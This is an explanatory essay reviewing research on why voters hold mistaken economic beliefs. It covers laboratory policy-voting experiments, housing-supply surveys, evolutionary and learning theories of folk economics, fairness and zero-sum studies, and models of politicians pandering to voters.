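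Dal Bó and colleagues think their results, if anything, understate the problem, because their subjects were able students and real policies are far more complicated than a table with four outcomes. A Spanish experiment gives the point about students some support. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, offered the same tax to students in Valencia, most of them from a large public university, and 72.5 per cent rejected it, compared with 53 per cent in the American sessions with the same voting rule. The Spanish instructions never used the word "tax" and also differed in small ways from the American ones, so the difference in students may not explain all of the extra 20 points.

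It is less clear that intelligence protects people. The American students also played a guessing game that economists use to measure how far someone thinks through other people's reasoning, and their scores did not predict their votes. But according to Ghidoni and colleagues' summary, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2024), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, found more support for efficient reforms among people of higher cognitive ability. Support also rose with a voter's confidence that other citizens would understand the reform and adjust to it, so an intelligent voter who lacks that confidence may reject a good reform.

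Other differences between the laboratory and politics make the experiment a poor guide to how often voters misjudge policies. Real voters can listen to parties and experts, or look at a place that has already tried the policy. Dal Bó and colleagues reply that politicians and newspapers often find it easier to repeat their audience's mistakes than to correct them. The experimenters also chose payoffs so that the direct and indirect effects conflict and the indirect ones are larger, and nobody has counted how many real policies are like that. Finally, the game's tax revenue disappears, whereas a real government can return or spend it. Someone who opposes a carbon tax may foresee its effect on emissions and doubt only that the government will give the money back, as many of the Americans whom Sapienza and Zingales surveyed did.

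Evidence from outside the student laboratory is thinner. *Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* (Dreyfuss, 2026) surveyed a large random sample of people in six American metropolitan areas about congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads. Respondents underestimated how much the charge would reduce traffic, and the more pessimistic they were, the more strongly they opposed it. That fits the theory, but people who dislike the charge for other reasons may also talk down its benefits. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the American experiment, in which pessimism was randomly assigned.

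### A reform for pessimists

If voters cannot easily learn to forecast other people's behaviour, a government could look for reforms that appeal to them even when their forecasts are wrong. Ghidoni and colleagues tested this idea with a priority rule, which fines a player who defects while the other cooperates and gives the money to the cooperator. They offered one group of 120 students the tax, another the tax with a priority payment of 5, and a third only a priority payment of 8. The payoffs below leave out the 5 that these experimenters also added to every payoff.

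| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect | Votes for the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma, no reform | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Tax | 3 | −3 | 2 | −4 | 27.5% |
| Tax with priority | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 41.7% |
| Priority only | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 70% |

A pessimistic student expects to cooperate after the reform while the other player keeps defecting. This student forecasts a loss of 3 from the tax, a gain of 2 from the tax with priority, and a gain of 6 from priority alone. But under either priority reform, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players cooperate and nobody collects the prize. The student votes for the reform because of a false forecast but still ends up better off.

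Some countries similarly move registered organ donors up the transplant waiting list. A person who doubts that others will register has a strong reason to register. If most people reason this way, the advantage on the list disappears, but more organs become available to everyone.

The rise from 27.5 to 41.7 per cent is the cleaner test because the two reforms carry the same taxes. Moving to priority alone removed the taxes, raised the prize, and increased the gain from a successful reform from 3 to 4. It also removed the direct cost, since a student who expects everyone to keep defecting now forecasts no loss. The jump to 70 per cent is what one would expect if voters judge a policy by its first effect, but because several things changed at once, we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from the prize.

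Under the plain tax, support for the reform was about 9 points higher for every extra 10 points of cooperation that students expected from it. Under priority alone, those expectations made almost no difference to the vote.

The forecasts also complicate the original explanation, because nearly two-thirds of the students who voted against a reform were too pessimistic about cooperation under it and too optimistic about cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma, which they had just played five times. They misjudged the existing policy as well as the proposed one, and a prize for cooperating does not correct that. Even with priority alone, 30 per cent voted against reform. The scheme also requires an act of cooperation that officials can observe, such as signing a donor register, and Ghidoni and colleagues leave open whether governments could adapt it to large-scale regulation.

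### Doubts about building more homes

Housing is a harder case for the theory. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025, Journal of Economic Perspectives) reports three surveys of people in American cities and suburbs between March 2022 and May 2023. Respondents imagined that looser building rules or better technology had greatly increased the number of homes in their region, usually by 10 per cent over five years, and predicted how the price of existing homes in their city would change. Only a quarter to a third predicted lower prices or rents, and between a third and a half predicted higher ones. In an earlier version, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), the share expecting lower prices was 30 to 40 per cent.

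The evidence suggests that building more homes lowers rents. One study that Elmendorf and colleagues cite finds that after Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building, its rents fell 20 to 30 per cent below those of a statistical comparison city. Another, from Germany, finds that a 1 per cent increase in the rate at which new homes are built lowers a city's average rent by 0.2 per cent. New buildings can raise rents on nearby streets by making a run-down area more attractive, but most studies of the areas where private developers prefer to build find no such rise.

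The same respondents did much better on other markets. Between 50 and 60 per cent predicted that a free-trade agreement would make consumer goods cheaper, that better fertiliser would lower the price of grain, and that training more plumbers would lower plumbers' wages. Fewer than a quarter predicted the opposite. Eighty-five per cent expected a shortage of new cars to push up the price of used ones.

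These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally overlook indirect effects. More grain lowers the price only because farmers with more to sell respond by accepting less for it. To connect the market for new cars to the market for used ones, respondents had to see that disappointed buyers would turn to second-hand cars. The housing question required no more reasoning than this, and the researchers had already told respondents that the homes would be built. If people can follow the argument for cars, neglect of indirect effects cannot by itself explain why they fail to follow it for houses.

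Self-interest does not explain the doubts either. Owners and renters made similar predictions, and more than 55 per cent of owners said they wanted lower prices. The question was not too complicated, since Elmendorf and colleagues report in the article's *Online Appendix* (2025) that the doubts persisted under several simpler wordings.

Experience is a more plausible explanation, and it would fit how the American students learned from playing both games. Used-car prices had recently jumped by 45 per cent during a widely reported shortage of new cars. Few people have seen a sudden increase in the number of homes, because the American housing stock grew by only 0.7 per cent a year between 2008 and 2023. But few respondents can have watched fertiliser bring down the price of grain, and they got that question right. Misleading everyday experience of housing may matter more. New homes usually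 cost more than old ones, developers build where they expect prices to rise, and tall apartment blocks stand in expensive cities. People could easily conclude from this that building makes housing more expensive, whereas they see nothing similar to mislead them about grain.

Elmendorf and colleagues looked for support for such explanations and found little. They asked about zero-sum thinking, numeracy, education and whether respondents had seen new building in places where prices were rising. The correlations with doubts about supply were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. One reason may be that many respondents had no belief to explain, only an opinion they made up on the spot, which political scientists call a non-attitude. People who took more than one of the surveys answered the housing question barely more consistently than if they had guessed, though they were consistent about their party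 and fairly consistent about cars and trade.

If people guessed at random between lower, unchanged and higher prices, about a third would choose each. The actual answers are not very far from that, with a tilt towards higher prices. The puzzle is then more why so many people have no theory of housing supply, when they have a serviceable one for cars, than why people hold a false one.

### Blame, remedies and persuasion

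Respondents had firmer opinions about who was to blame for high housing costs. From a list of eleven possible culprits, they most often picked developers and landlords, and people who blamed these groups in August 2022 tended to blame them again in May 2023. Respondents rarely picked homeowners, environmentalists or anti-development campaigners, the groups that scholars of the housing shortage usually hold responsible.

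Dal Bó and colleagues' theory fits people's preferred remedies better than it fits their price forecasts. In a separate study by Elmendorf and colleagues of state housing policies, more than 85 per cent of respondents backed rent control, limits on property tax, help with down payments and restrictions on Wall Street's ownership of homes. Measures to make development cheaper or to allow more market-rate housing, meaning homes sold or rented at market prices, had the least support.

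Help with a down payment has an obvious direct benefit because it gives the buyer more money. The cost appears when all the other buyers have more money too. Abramson and Landvoigt, in the same issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, simulated a grant of $100,000 to every owner-occupier in San Francisco, with the number of homes fixed, and found that house prices and rents both rose. New market-rate homes, by contrast, help people who could never afford one only indirectly, when richer households move in and stop competing for older homes. Subsidised homes visibly help the people who move into them. When Elmendorf and colleagues asked about "subsidized affordable housing" instead of market-rate housing, support for allowing more of it rose by about 25 points.

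Respondents might choose much the same remedies out of blame, because rent control and restrictions on investors also punish the people they hold responsible. The surveys cannot separate the two influences. Respondents' price forecasts were only weakly related to their support for more building (correlations between about 0 and 0.2), whereas forecasts in the laboratory had a large effect on votes. Noise in the survey answers probably explains part of the difference, since answers that change from one survey to the next cannot correlate strongly with anything.

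Weak opinions should be easy to change. Elmendorf and colleagues tested this in survey experiments that gave people economic information or advocacy videos about housing. Some of these had large effects on both beliefs and policy preferences, two to three times the typical effect in earlier studies of economic information and political advocacy. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, telling people that nearly all experts agreed moved few of them toward the experts' view. Explaining how a market works may persuade people better than reporting what economists think, although the two sets of experiments dealt with different subjects.

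If one message can change people's opinions, the next may change them again. People can turn against new housing even if nobody refutes the economics of supply. In an experiment by Monkkonen and Manville that Nall and colleagues describe, emphasising the developer's profits cut support for new housing by 20 percentage points.

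## Why do trade and profit look like someone's loss?

Many people turn against new homes when they hear about the developer's profit, though they could take it as a sign that buyers value the homes at more than they cost to build. Boyer and Petersen trace such reactions to habits of mind that evolved when people lived in small groups and knew almost everyone they dealt with. Their theory of where folk-economic beliefs come from is the most ambitious one, but researchers have tested only parts of it.

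### From intuition to opinion

For most of their history, humans lived in small bands of foragers and exchanged food, tools and help. They repeatedly needed to notice who ate without helping, find reliable partners, and know who would take their side in a quarrel. According to Boyer and Petersen, the human mind evolved a specialised inference system for each of these problems. Each system responds to one kind of information and applies its own rules automatically, so people are aware of the conclusion but not of the steps that led to it. In face recognition, for example, a few marks in the right arrangement are enough to make someone see a face, whether or not they want to.

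Five mental systems matter most for beliefs about the economy. Free-rider detection helps people notice those who take a benefit without contributing. Partner choice leads people to prefer partners with a known reputation, and to expect equal shares when they contribute equally. Communal sharing is the pooling of goods whose supply depends on luck, such as large game, so that a hunter who comes home with nothing still eats. Coalitional psychology is how people keep track of alliances, and it makes them see a rival's gain as a loss. Ownership psychology makes people see a thing as belonging to whoever first had it or put work into it.

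News about the economy can activate these systems if it contains the right cues, even though none of them evolved to deal with tariffs or inflation. This produces an intuition, such as a sense that dealing with strangers is dangerous. People then put the intuition into words, or attach it to something they have heard, and arrive at an explicit belief such as "the market is bad". Beliefs also change as they pass between people, because listeners remember fragments and use the same intuitions to rebuild the rest. As a result, beliefs that fit those intuitions spread more easily.

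Boyer and Petersen apply this theory to eight beliefs.

| Folk-economic belief | What makes it compelling, on the theory |
|---|---|
| International trade is zero-sum and harmful | Coalitional psychology |
| Immigrants steal jobs | Coalitional psychology and free-rider detection |
| Immigrants abuse the welfare system | Coalitional psychology and free-rider detection |
| Welfare programmes are necessary, but scroungers abuse them | Communal sharing and free-rider detection |
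| Markets are bad for society | Partner choice |
| The profit motive harms general welfare | Partner choice |
| Labour is the source of value | Ownership psychology |
| Price regulation does what regulators intend | Free-rider detection, and the lack of any system for thinking about supply |

People distrust markets because of features that economists regard as conveniences. A shopper needs to know nothing about the baker except the price of the bread, and can go to a different baker tomorrow. But human minds are adapted to choosing partners by reputation, so anonymous deals with no promise of another seem risky, especially when the other party is a large company.

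In Boyer and Petersen's explanation of why people support price regulation, a landlord who raises the rent without improving the home resembles a cheat, and a rent ceiling seems to stop the cheating. They also argue that no evolved system takes in information about why landlords offer homes in the first place, because among foragers the way people shared meat had little effect on how much they hunted. This would explain why voters neglect indirect effects. But most of the Americans whom Elmendorf and colleagues surveyed understood that better fertiliser lowers the price of grain, so people can reason about supply in at least some markets. The theory might survive if people stop thinking about supply only when they suspect somebody of cheating, as many suspect landlords and developers. Boyer and Petersen acknowledge that nobody has tested this part of their argument directly.

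### Trade as a contest, immigrants as free-riders

Suppose an American reads the headline "China sells more to the U.S. than to Russia". An economist would point out that Americans received goods they wanted. In Boyer and Petersen's account, the headline instead activates coalitional psychology, because a nation looks like an alliance, with members and outsiders, supposedly shared interests, and an army. Money going to a rival alliance feels like a threat, and the reader looks for a reason and finds one in speeches and newspapers, for example that foreigners now make the things Americans used to make.

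On this view, the zero-sum assumption suited ancestral conditions, in which alliances competed for status and supporters that one side could often gain only at the other's expense. The theory predicts that Americans will rarely worry that growth in Vermont impoverishes Texas, and that trade with Britain will bother them less than identical trade with China. Both predictions are plausible, but they do not distinguish this theory from its competitors, because even a person with no coalitional instincts might sensibly hesitate to enrich a military rival.

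Immigration involves a second system, which detects free riders. Newcomers to any group look like free riders because they receive some of the benefits of membership before contributing anything. Experiments have found hostility to newcomers even in imaginary groups. When the group is a nation, the result is an intuition that immigrants are using something they are not entitled to, with no clear idea of what that is. This intuition becomes the belief that immigrants steal jobs when people are discussing work, or that they live on benefits when the subject is taxes.

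This explains how the same person can believe both that immigrants take jobs and that they draw unemployment benefit, although one immigrant would not usually do both at once. (Both beliefs could be true of different immigrants.) It also implies that immigrants will find it hard to win acceptance by changing what they do, because both working and not working can look like taking, and that only visible sacrifice for the common good should help.

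### Why ignorance, self-interest and bias fall short

Ignorance does not explain why so many people see trade and profit as someone's loss, because it would produce scattered opinions rather than a shared error. Self-interest cannot explain why many people dislike markets that serve them well. Caplan blames voters' errors on biases, such as anti-foreign and anti-market bias, which is a better explanation because it at least predicts the direction of the errors. Boyer and Petersen object that a bias is often only a new description of what it should explain. Saying that people oppose imports because they have an anti-foreign bias adds little to the observation that they oppose imports.

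One could make the same complaint about a theory that explains thinking in coalitions by saying the mind has a system for it. The defence is that psychologists and anthropologists had found evidence of these systems in research unrelated to trade or immigration. The strength of that defence depends on the evidence for each system.

The evidence is best for opinions about welfare. People tend to mix up individuals they have put in the same mental category, so Petersen ran a series of experiments to test whom participants confused with whom in memory. Participants confused lazy welfare recipients with people who cheat in everyday life, and unlucky recipients with people who return favours. They did so whatever their politics, in both Denmark and the United States. Aarøe and Petersen then gave Scandinavians and Americans two sentences suggesting that a particular recipient was either lazy or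 unlucky, and the usual difference between the two populations in support for welfare disappeared.

These results are impressive because a few words outweighed the effect of growing up with very different welfare states. They show that Danes and Americans use the same idea of a cheat when they think about welfare. That idea could be learned rather than innate, since parents in both countries teach their children not to take more than their share.

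Sznycer, Ermer and Tooby, who welcome the evolutionary approach, suggest that it could also explain why some economic questions don't interest people. People seem to pay attention to whether incomes have become too unequal, but not to many other questions that matter to a modern economy. This might help explain why so many Americans had no settled opinion about housing supply but were sure who was to blame for high rents.

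### Objections to the theory

Boyer and Petersen's article drew 32 commentaries in the journal that published it. One objection is that several combinations of systems could explain each belief. Hostility to imports could equally come from coalitional psychology, free-rider detection (if foreign firms seem to win by underpaying their workers), or ownership psychology (if workers feel they own the jobs they have done for years). Boyer and Petersen accept that more than one system can support a belief, and think this strengthens the belief. But without an independent way to tell which systems are active, the theory can accommodate almost any belief after the fact. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non-sense?*, adds that researchers can always propose another system for another problem our ancestors might have faced.

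Another objection is that many people do not hold these beliefs. Bendixen cites a Gallup poll of 142 countries in which 29 per cent of respondents thought immigrants took jobs from citizens, while 27 per cent thought they took jobs citizens did not want. In an international survey by the Pew Research Center, 80 per cent called trade generally good and 64 per cent said the same of free markets. Boyer and Petersen reply that these opinions are folk-economic beliefs too, since they are widespread. This fits their definition but makes the theory less informative, because it was supposed to predict which beliefs would become widespread. The surveys are not decisive either, because people can approve of trade in general and still want tariffs on a particular rival, as the American polls on Chinese goods showed.

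Bendixen's main complaint is that the theory neglects culture. The evidence comes partly from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. In rich Western countries the usual offer is 40 to 50 per cent. When Henrich and colleagues ran the game in small-scale societies, the Machiguenga of Peru offered much less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often offered more than half, and often refused such offers, probably because a large gift in their societies puts the receiver under an obligation. People in similar environments sometimes behaved quite differently. Players seem to have brought local customs into the game, which would be unexpected if universal systems simply responded to the situation. However, the game measures how people behave in exchanges, which can differ from what they think about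 the economy.

Even the evidence for free-rider detection has another interpretation. Much of it comes from a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most succeed when it concerns cheating, such as underage drinking. Bendixen points out that people also succeed when the rule is a social norm unrelated to cooperation. Humans may therefore have evolved to learn and enforce whatever norms surround them, not specifically to catch cheats.

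Boyer and Petersen (2018) answer in *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy* that evolved systems need not produce uniform beliefs. A child's surroundings calibrate these systems during development, and adults adopt the opinions of their coalitions. This brings the two sides closer, since Bendixen agrees that evolution shaped social psychology but disputes how much specific content it supplied. However, if upbringing and coalition can push a belief in either direction, the theory predicts fewer beliefs in advance.

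Other commentators proposed that objections to trade and profit come mostly from moral intuitions. People's principles of fairness can conflict with the economist's habit of adding up gains and losses. Someone who condemns a price increase may not be predicting its effects, in which case a theory of mistaken beliefs has no mistake to explain.

### When is a price unfair?

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) looked for the rules behind such judgements. They telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver, described something a business had done, and asked whether it was acceptable or unfair.

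| What the business did | People asked | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| A shop raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 107 | 82% |
| A grocer charged 30 cents more for lettuce after paying 30 cents more for it | 101 | 21% |
| A landlord raised the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant would have to move | 151 | 25% |
| A landlord raised the rent because the tenant's new job nearby made moving unlikely | 157 | 91% |
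| A copy shop cut its employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others would work for $7 | 98 | 83% |
| A copy shop paid $7 to a replacement after an employee on $9 left | 125 | 27% |

These respondents accepted profit in itself. They thought it fair for a business to protect its usual profit, even at the expense of a tenant on a fixed income, but unfair to increase it by exploiting someone's weak position. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler call this principle dual entitlement: customers and workers are entitled to their usual terms, and the firm to its usual profit. Most respondents even thought it fair for a furniture maker to keep half of the savings when its costs fell.

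The objection to the higher shovel price is easy to defend if one considers only that morning. The town has a fixed number of shovels, so the extra $5 moves from the customer to the shop and creates nothing. Economists point to the indirect effects of a higher price, which leaves more shovels for those willing to pay most and gives shops a reason to stock extra before the next storm. Someone could understand all this and still object, because willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has as well as how much they need a shovel.

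The answers to another pair of questions are harder to defend. When a company in a town with high unemployment and no inflation cut wages by 7 per cent, 62 per cent of respondents called it unfair. When a company in a similar town with 12 per cent inflation raised wages by 5 per cent, only 22 per cent did. The workers lost about the same purchasing power in each case. People appear to have judged by the sum of money and overlooked what it would buy.

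### What is profit for?

Hostility to profit goes beyond particular prices. In the first of the seven studies in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) asked Americans about real firms and industries, and participants tended to think that the more profitable ones did less good for society. Those answers could reflect knowledge of particular industries, so the psychologists also described hypothetical organisations and varied only whether they called them for-profit or non-profit. Participants expected the for-profit version to do more harm. In a further study, participants thought a firm could become more profitable in the long run by doing more harm to society.

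The label does carry some information. Owners of an ordinary company can keep what they save by cutting corners, while the managers of a non-profit cannot distribute a surplus to owners, so some extra suspicion of the company is reasonable. But participants seem to have overlooked that the same owners lose money if customers go elsewhere. When people were prompted to think about a firm's long-run incentives, they became less hostile to profit, whereas a prompt to think about the short run changed nothing. This resembles the neglect of indirect effects, because a firm's profit on today's sale is easier to see than the pressure to keep its customers.

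### Who gains from buying a shirt?

A purchase between two willing people is the simplest case in which both sides should gain. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2022), in *Win–Win Denial*, asked 86 people to judge eight purchases and four swaps of goods. Participants rated how well off each person in the exchange was afterwards, from −5 (worse than before) to +5 (better than before).

In one purchase, Sam paid Matt, a car dealer, $33,000 for a Toyota. On average, participants rated Matt at 3.09 and Sam at −0.02, as if buying the car had done Sam no good. About 40 per cent said that Matt had gained and Sam had lost. Across the eight purchases, an average of 30 per cent said that the seller had gained and the buyer had lost, while 55 per cent said that both had gained. The most common answer for every purchase was that both had gained, but fewer than half of participants gave it for a bottle of olive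 oil and a chocolate bar.

Some participants might have taken "better off" to mean having more money, so Johnson and colleagues repeated the study with 85 other people and asked how much each person had "benefited". Participants now thought the buyer had lost in an average of 1.2 of the eight purchases, compared with 2.5 under the old wording. They still thought buyers lost more often than sellers, whose average was 0.35. That difference was 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual conventions in psychology. However, the new wording may understate the belief, because someone can benefit from a purchase that was not worth the price.

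One explanation is that people overvalue money compared to what it buys. Johnson and colleagues call this intuitive mercantilism, after the old doctrine that a country grows rich by piling up money from exports. It explains why sellers, who end up with the money, seem to do better than buyers. If it is right, people should judge purchases less harshly when money isn't mentioned. Another group of participants read that Sally had worked for an hour and a half to pay for a shirt, instead of reading that she had paid $30. The buyer seemed to lose in 2.0 purchases, compared with 2.5 in the group that read prices, but a difference that small between separate groups could be due to chance. A version of the experiment in which the same people saw both descriptions gave firmer support.

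People may also fail to consider why someone would make a purchase. When the description added that Sally bought the shirt "because she wanted" it, which readers could have guessed, participants thought buyers lost in only 1.1 of the eight purchases, 0.66 standard deviations fewer than without those words. Specific reasons, such as Sally's love of a singer who had once worn the same kind of shirt, worked no better. The share of participants who thought at least one of the twelve deals brought no overall gain fell from 88 to 39 per cent.

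The results for swaps fit poorly with the idea that people have an evolved understanding of exchange. The traders were friends, neighbours, cousins and colleagues, which is close to the setting in which that understanding supposedly evolved. Yet on average only 30 per cent of participants said that both traders gained, far fewer than for purchases from shops, and 37 per cent said that neither was better or worse off. The choice of goods may partly explain this, since swapping one hamburger for another gives little reason to think that anybody gained much. The bias towards whoever receives the money is also unlikely to have evolved directly in foraging bands, which had no money, although it could have grown out of some older habit.

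### Zero-sum thinking and family history

If zero-sum thinking comes from experience, it should vary with what people and their families have lived through. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. They asked how far respondents agreed that one group's gain generally comes at another's expense, using four separate statements about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, and income classes. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

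The idea comes from the anthropologist George Foster, who found an "image of limited good" in rural Mexico in the 1960s. Where land and livestock are scarce and techniques hardly change, one family can often gain only if another loses, so zero-sum thinking describes local life accurately. People who grow up while incomes are rising should be less prone to it.

The survey results fit that prediction. Respondents used a five-step scale to rate income relative to other families at the time, for their own household and for those of their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents on the father's side. Each step the family had climbed, in any of the three generations, was associated with a score about 0.02 lower. Someone whose family rose one step every generation would therefore score roughly 0.3 standard deviations lower than someone whose family stayed on the same step. Downward moves made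 no clear difference. Immigrants scored 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. Immigrants' children scored between these two groups.

These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who believe that wealth can grow may be more willing to emigrate or start a business, and they may pass both that outlook and their wealth on to their children. Memories of a great-grandfather's relative income are also unreliable, although Chinoy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured mobility by occupation.

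The results on enslavement need more caution. Slavery enriched some people by robbing others, so it would be a natural source of zero-sum beliefs. Black respondents had the highest average scores of any racial group, but those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored only 0.02 higher than other Black respondents. Among white respondents, the few who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.14 higher than the rest. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that slavery and the racism that followed it affected all Black Americans, whether or not their own ancestors were enslaved, which would narrow the gap among Black respondents.

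Another possibility is that some respondents agree with whatever a survey puts to them. In the later waves, nearly 5 per cent said that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their ancestors. That share would be about 12 million American adults, but the government interned only about 120,000 people. Such respondents would also tend to agree with the zero-sum statements. Chinoy and colleagues report that their core results hold when they reword the statements to guard against this and when they keep only the most attentive respondents. The results on income mobility are still safer, because they do not depend on respondents agreeing with a statement.

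People with higher zero-sum scores were more supportive of redistribution, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and limits on immigration. Self-interest does not explain this. Among households with incomes under $25,000, support for redistribution, also measured from 0 to 1, was 0.04 higher at the top of the zero-sum scale than at the bottom. Among those with incomes over $100,000, who would pay for redistribution, the difference was 0.12. For both figures, the zero-sum score excludes the statement about income classes, which overlaps with the question of redistribution.

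### Evolved or learned?

The best evidence for learning comes from outside the United States. Respondents to the World Values Survey place themselves between two statements, "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Chinoy and colleagues compared about 91,000 people by how fast their country's economy had grown during their first twenty years, allowing for age, country and year of birth. Those who grew up during faster growth gave less zero-sum answers. Children do not choose their country's growth rate, so this result is much harder to explain by the character of the people who prosper. The effect is small, however. Annual growth that was five percentage points faster was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

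The American survey also casts some doubt on highly specialised systems. Respondents who saw trade as zero-sum tended to see ethnic groups and income classes that way too, and a single general tendency accounted for more than half the variation in the four answers. A general lesson about how people get ahead would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Coalitional psychology fits the differences between parties better. Democrats were more zero-sum than Republicans about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans were more zero-sum about non-citizens.

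A comparison of two cities with opposite economic systems suggests that people everywhere share some ideas about fair prices. For *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (1991), Shiller, Boycko and Korobov interviewed people in Moscow and New York in 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed. They asked whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand is high. About two-thirds in each city said no. If people learned their ideas of a fair price mainly from their economic system, the answers should have differed between the cities. People might have learned the same idea from something the cities had in common, such as family life or school, but neither communist teaching nor capitalist experience easily explains the result.

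Evolution and learning may explain different things. The Moscow comparison and the welfare experiments concern what people count as cheating or exploitation, on which people from different societies agree closely. The growth and mobility results concern how often people expect one person's gain to be another's loss, which seems to depend partly on what they have seen. A child in one of Foster's villages who concluded that wealth is limited would have been right about the village. The belief would become wrong only if the child moved to a place where incomes were rising, or if incomes began to rise in the village.

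## Why do politicians act on the same beliefs?

Politicians grow up in the same places as their voters and may have learned the same beliefs about trade, profit and wages. They also need votes, which gives them a reason to act on those beliefs even when they know better. A minister who defends a steel tariff could be sincerely mistaken or could be pandering, which means choosing a policy one thinks is worse because voters prefer it. The speech would sound much the same either way. Caplan allows that some leaders may cater to popular prejudices cynically while others reached the top because they shared them. Better economic advice might help a mistaken minister, but it would not help one who already knows the tariff is the worse policy.

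### Why a voter can afford to be wrong

Economists traditionally blamed bad voting on rational ignorance, the idea that voters have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never decides an election. Caplan objects that this does not explain why many people have confident opinions about immigration and get angry when contradicted. He proposes rational irrationality instead. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold (it feels better to blame foreigners for a recession than to blame ourselves), and people indulge in them when being wrong does them little harm.

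Suppose the worse of two policies would cost each voter $1,000, and a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost to that voter of voting for the worse policy is a hundredth of a cent. By contrast, someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking can ruin their own life. The same person may therefore think more carefully about drinking than about tariffs. But if most voters make the same mistake about a policy, everyone loses $1,000.

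This sum counts only the voter's own loss, although Caplan also argues that people vote for whatever they think is best for society. The blog post *Economics and voter irrationality* points out that a bad belief does harm voters who care about others when the country does badly. If the worse policy costs each of 300 million people $1,000, a single vote for it has an expected cost to the country of $30,000. A voter who gave a stranger's dollar a thousandth of the weight of their own would still value that at about $30, enough to justify an evening's reading. Caplan's theory therefore assumes that voters are public-spirited when they choose a policy but not when they decide how hard to think about it. Many people may be like that, but the tiny influence of one vote does not explain why.

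The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman had a simpler reply to Caplan. He argued that most people have never heard the economists' arguments, which are counterintuitive anyway. Housing experiments by Elmendorf and colleagues give this some support. Brief explanations changed many people's minds, which would be surprising if people were protecting beliefs they enjoyed. Shared intuitions about cheating and rivalry could make uninformed people err in the same direction, even if they don't enjoy their mistaken beliefs.

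### Four biases, and whether errors cancel out

Caplan sorts the public's mistakes into four biases. Anti-market bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of markets. It goes with a large overestimate of profits. Americans' average guess at a typical firm's rate of profit was near 50 per cent. Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. People worry about their country's trade balance, but nobody worries about California's balance with Nevada. Make-work bias is a tendency to equate prosperity with employment instead of production. Yet Americans grew far richer while the share needed to feed the country fell from nearly 95 per cent in 1800 to 3 per cent in recent times. Pessimistic bias is a tendency to think economic conditions are worse than they are. In the 1990s, for example, most Americans thought that real incomes had been falling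 for decades.

The choice of these four is open to question. *Economics and voter irrationality* would have expected economists to complain more about the neglect of opportunity cost and of externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's smoke. People who overlook externalities will trust markets too much, so omitting that mistake makes the list of public errors a better fit for Caplan's preferred remedy, which is to leave more decisions to markets.

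Many economists and political scientists thought that voters' errors hardly mattered because they cancel out. Suppose 10 million people vote in a two-candidate election, and 9.9 million of them know nothing and choose at random. Each candidate gets about 4.95 million of their votes. If the 100,000 informed voters split 70 to 30, their favourite wins by about 40,000 votes, a margin that chance will almost never overturn. A nearly ignorant electorate then makes the same choice as an informed one.

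Caplan accepts the arithmetic but denies that the errors are random. If 51 per cent of the uninformed vote for the worse candidate, that candidate leads among them by 198,000 votes and wins even if all 100,000 informed voters vote for the other. So a mistaken belief does not have to be widespread or strongly held to decide an election. The Americans who seemed to be half guessing about housing supply, but leaned towards expecting higher prices, could still swing a vote on new building.

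Uninformed voters might also do well by following someone who has studied the question. The philosopher Loren Lomasky argued against Caplan that Americans vote for candidates rather than policies, and that members of Congress are full-time professionals with plenty of access to information. Voters who cannot name their representative can hardly control how that person votes on cheese imports, though they can remove a government that has done badly. Caplan doubts that voters judge by results. Politicians work hard to find out which policies people want, and when they boast of results, they usually mean that they passed a law, not that the law worked.

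Voters take cues from politicians. Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, describes a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler, in which eight American state legislators wrote to constituents about their positions on issues such as the minimum wage. Constituents became more likely to agree with the legislator's position, whether or not the letter gave arguments for it. Those who had disagreed did not think less of the legislator. On many issues, then, politicians have more freedom than they may think. But a legislator who misunderstands an issue can spread that misunderstanding to voters.

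### When an informed politician follows the public

In several models, a politician learns that the popular policy is the wrong one and must decide what to do. In work by the political scientists Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts, as described by Snyder (2011), voters re-elect an incumbent who made a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

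Suppose a president knows that a popular tariff will do harm and cares only about re-election. If there is a 30 per cent chance that voters will learn the truth before the election, imposing the tariff gives a 70 per cent chance of re-election and refusing gives 30 per cent. If voters are more likely than not to learn the truth in time, refusing gives the better chance of re-election.

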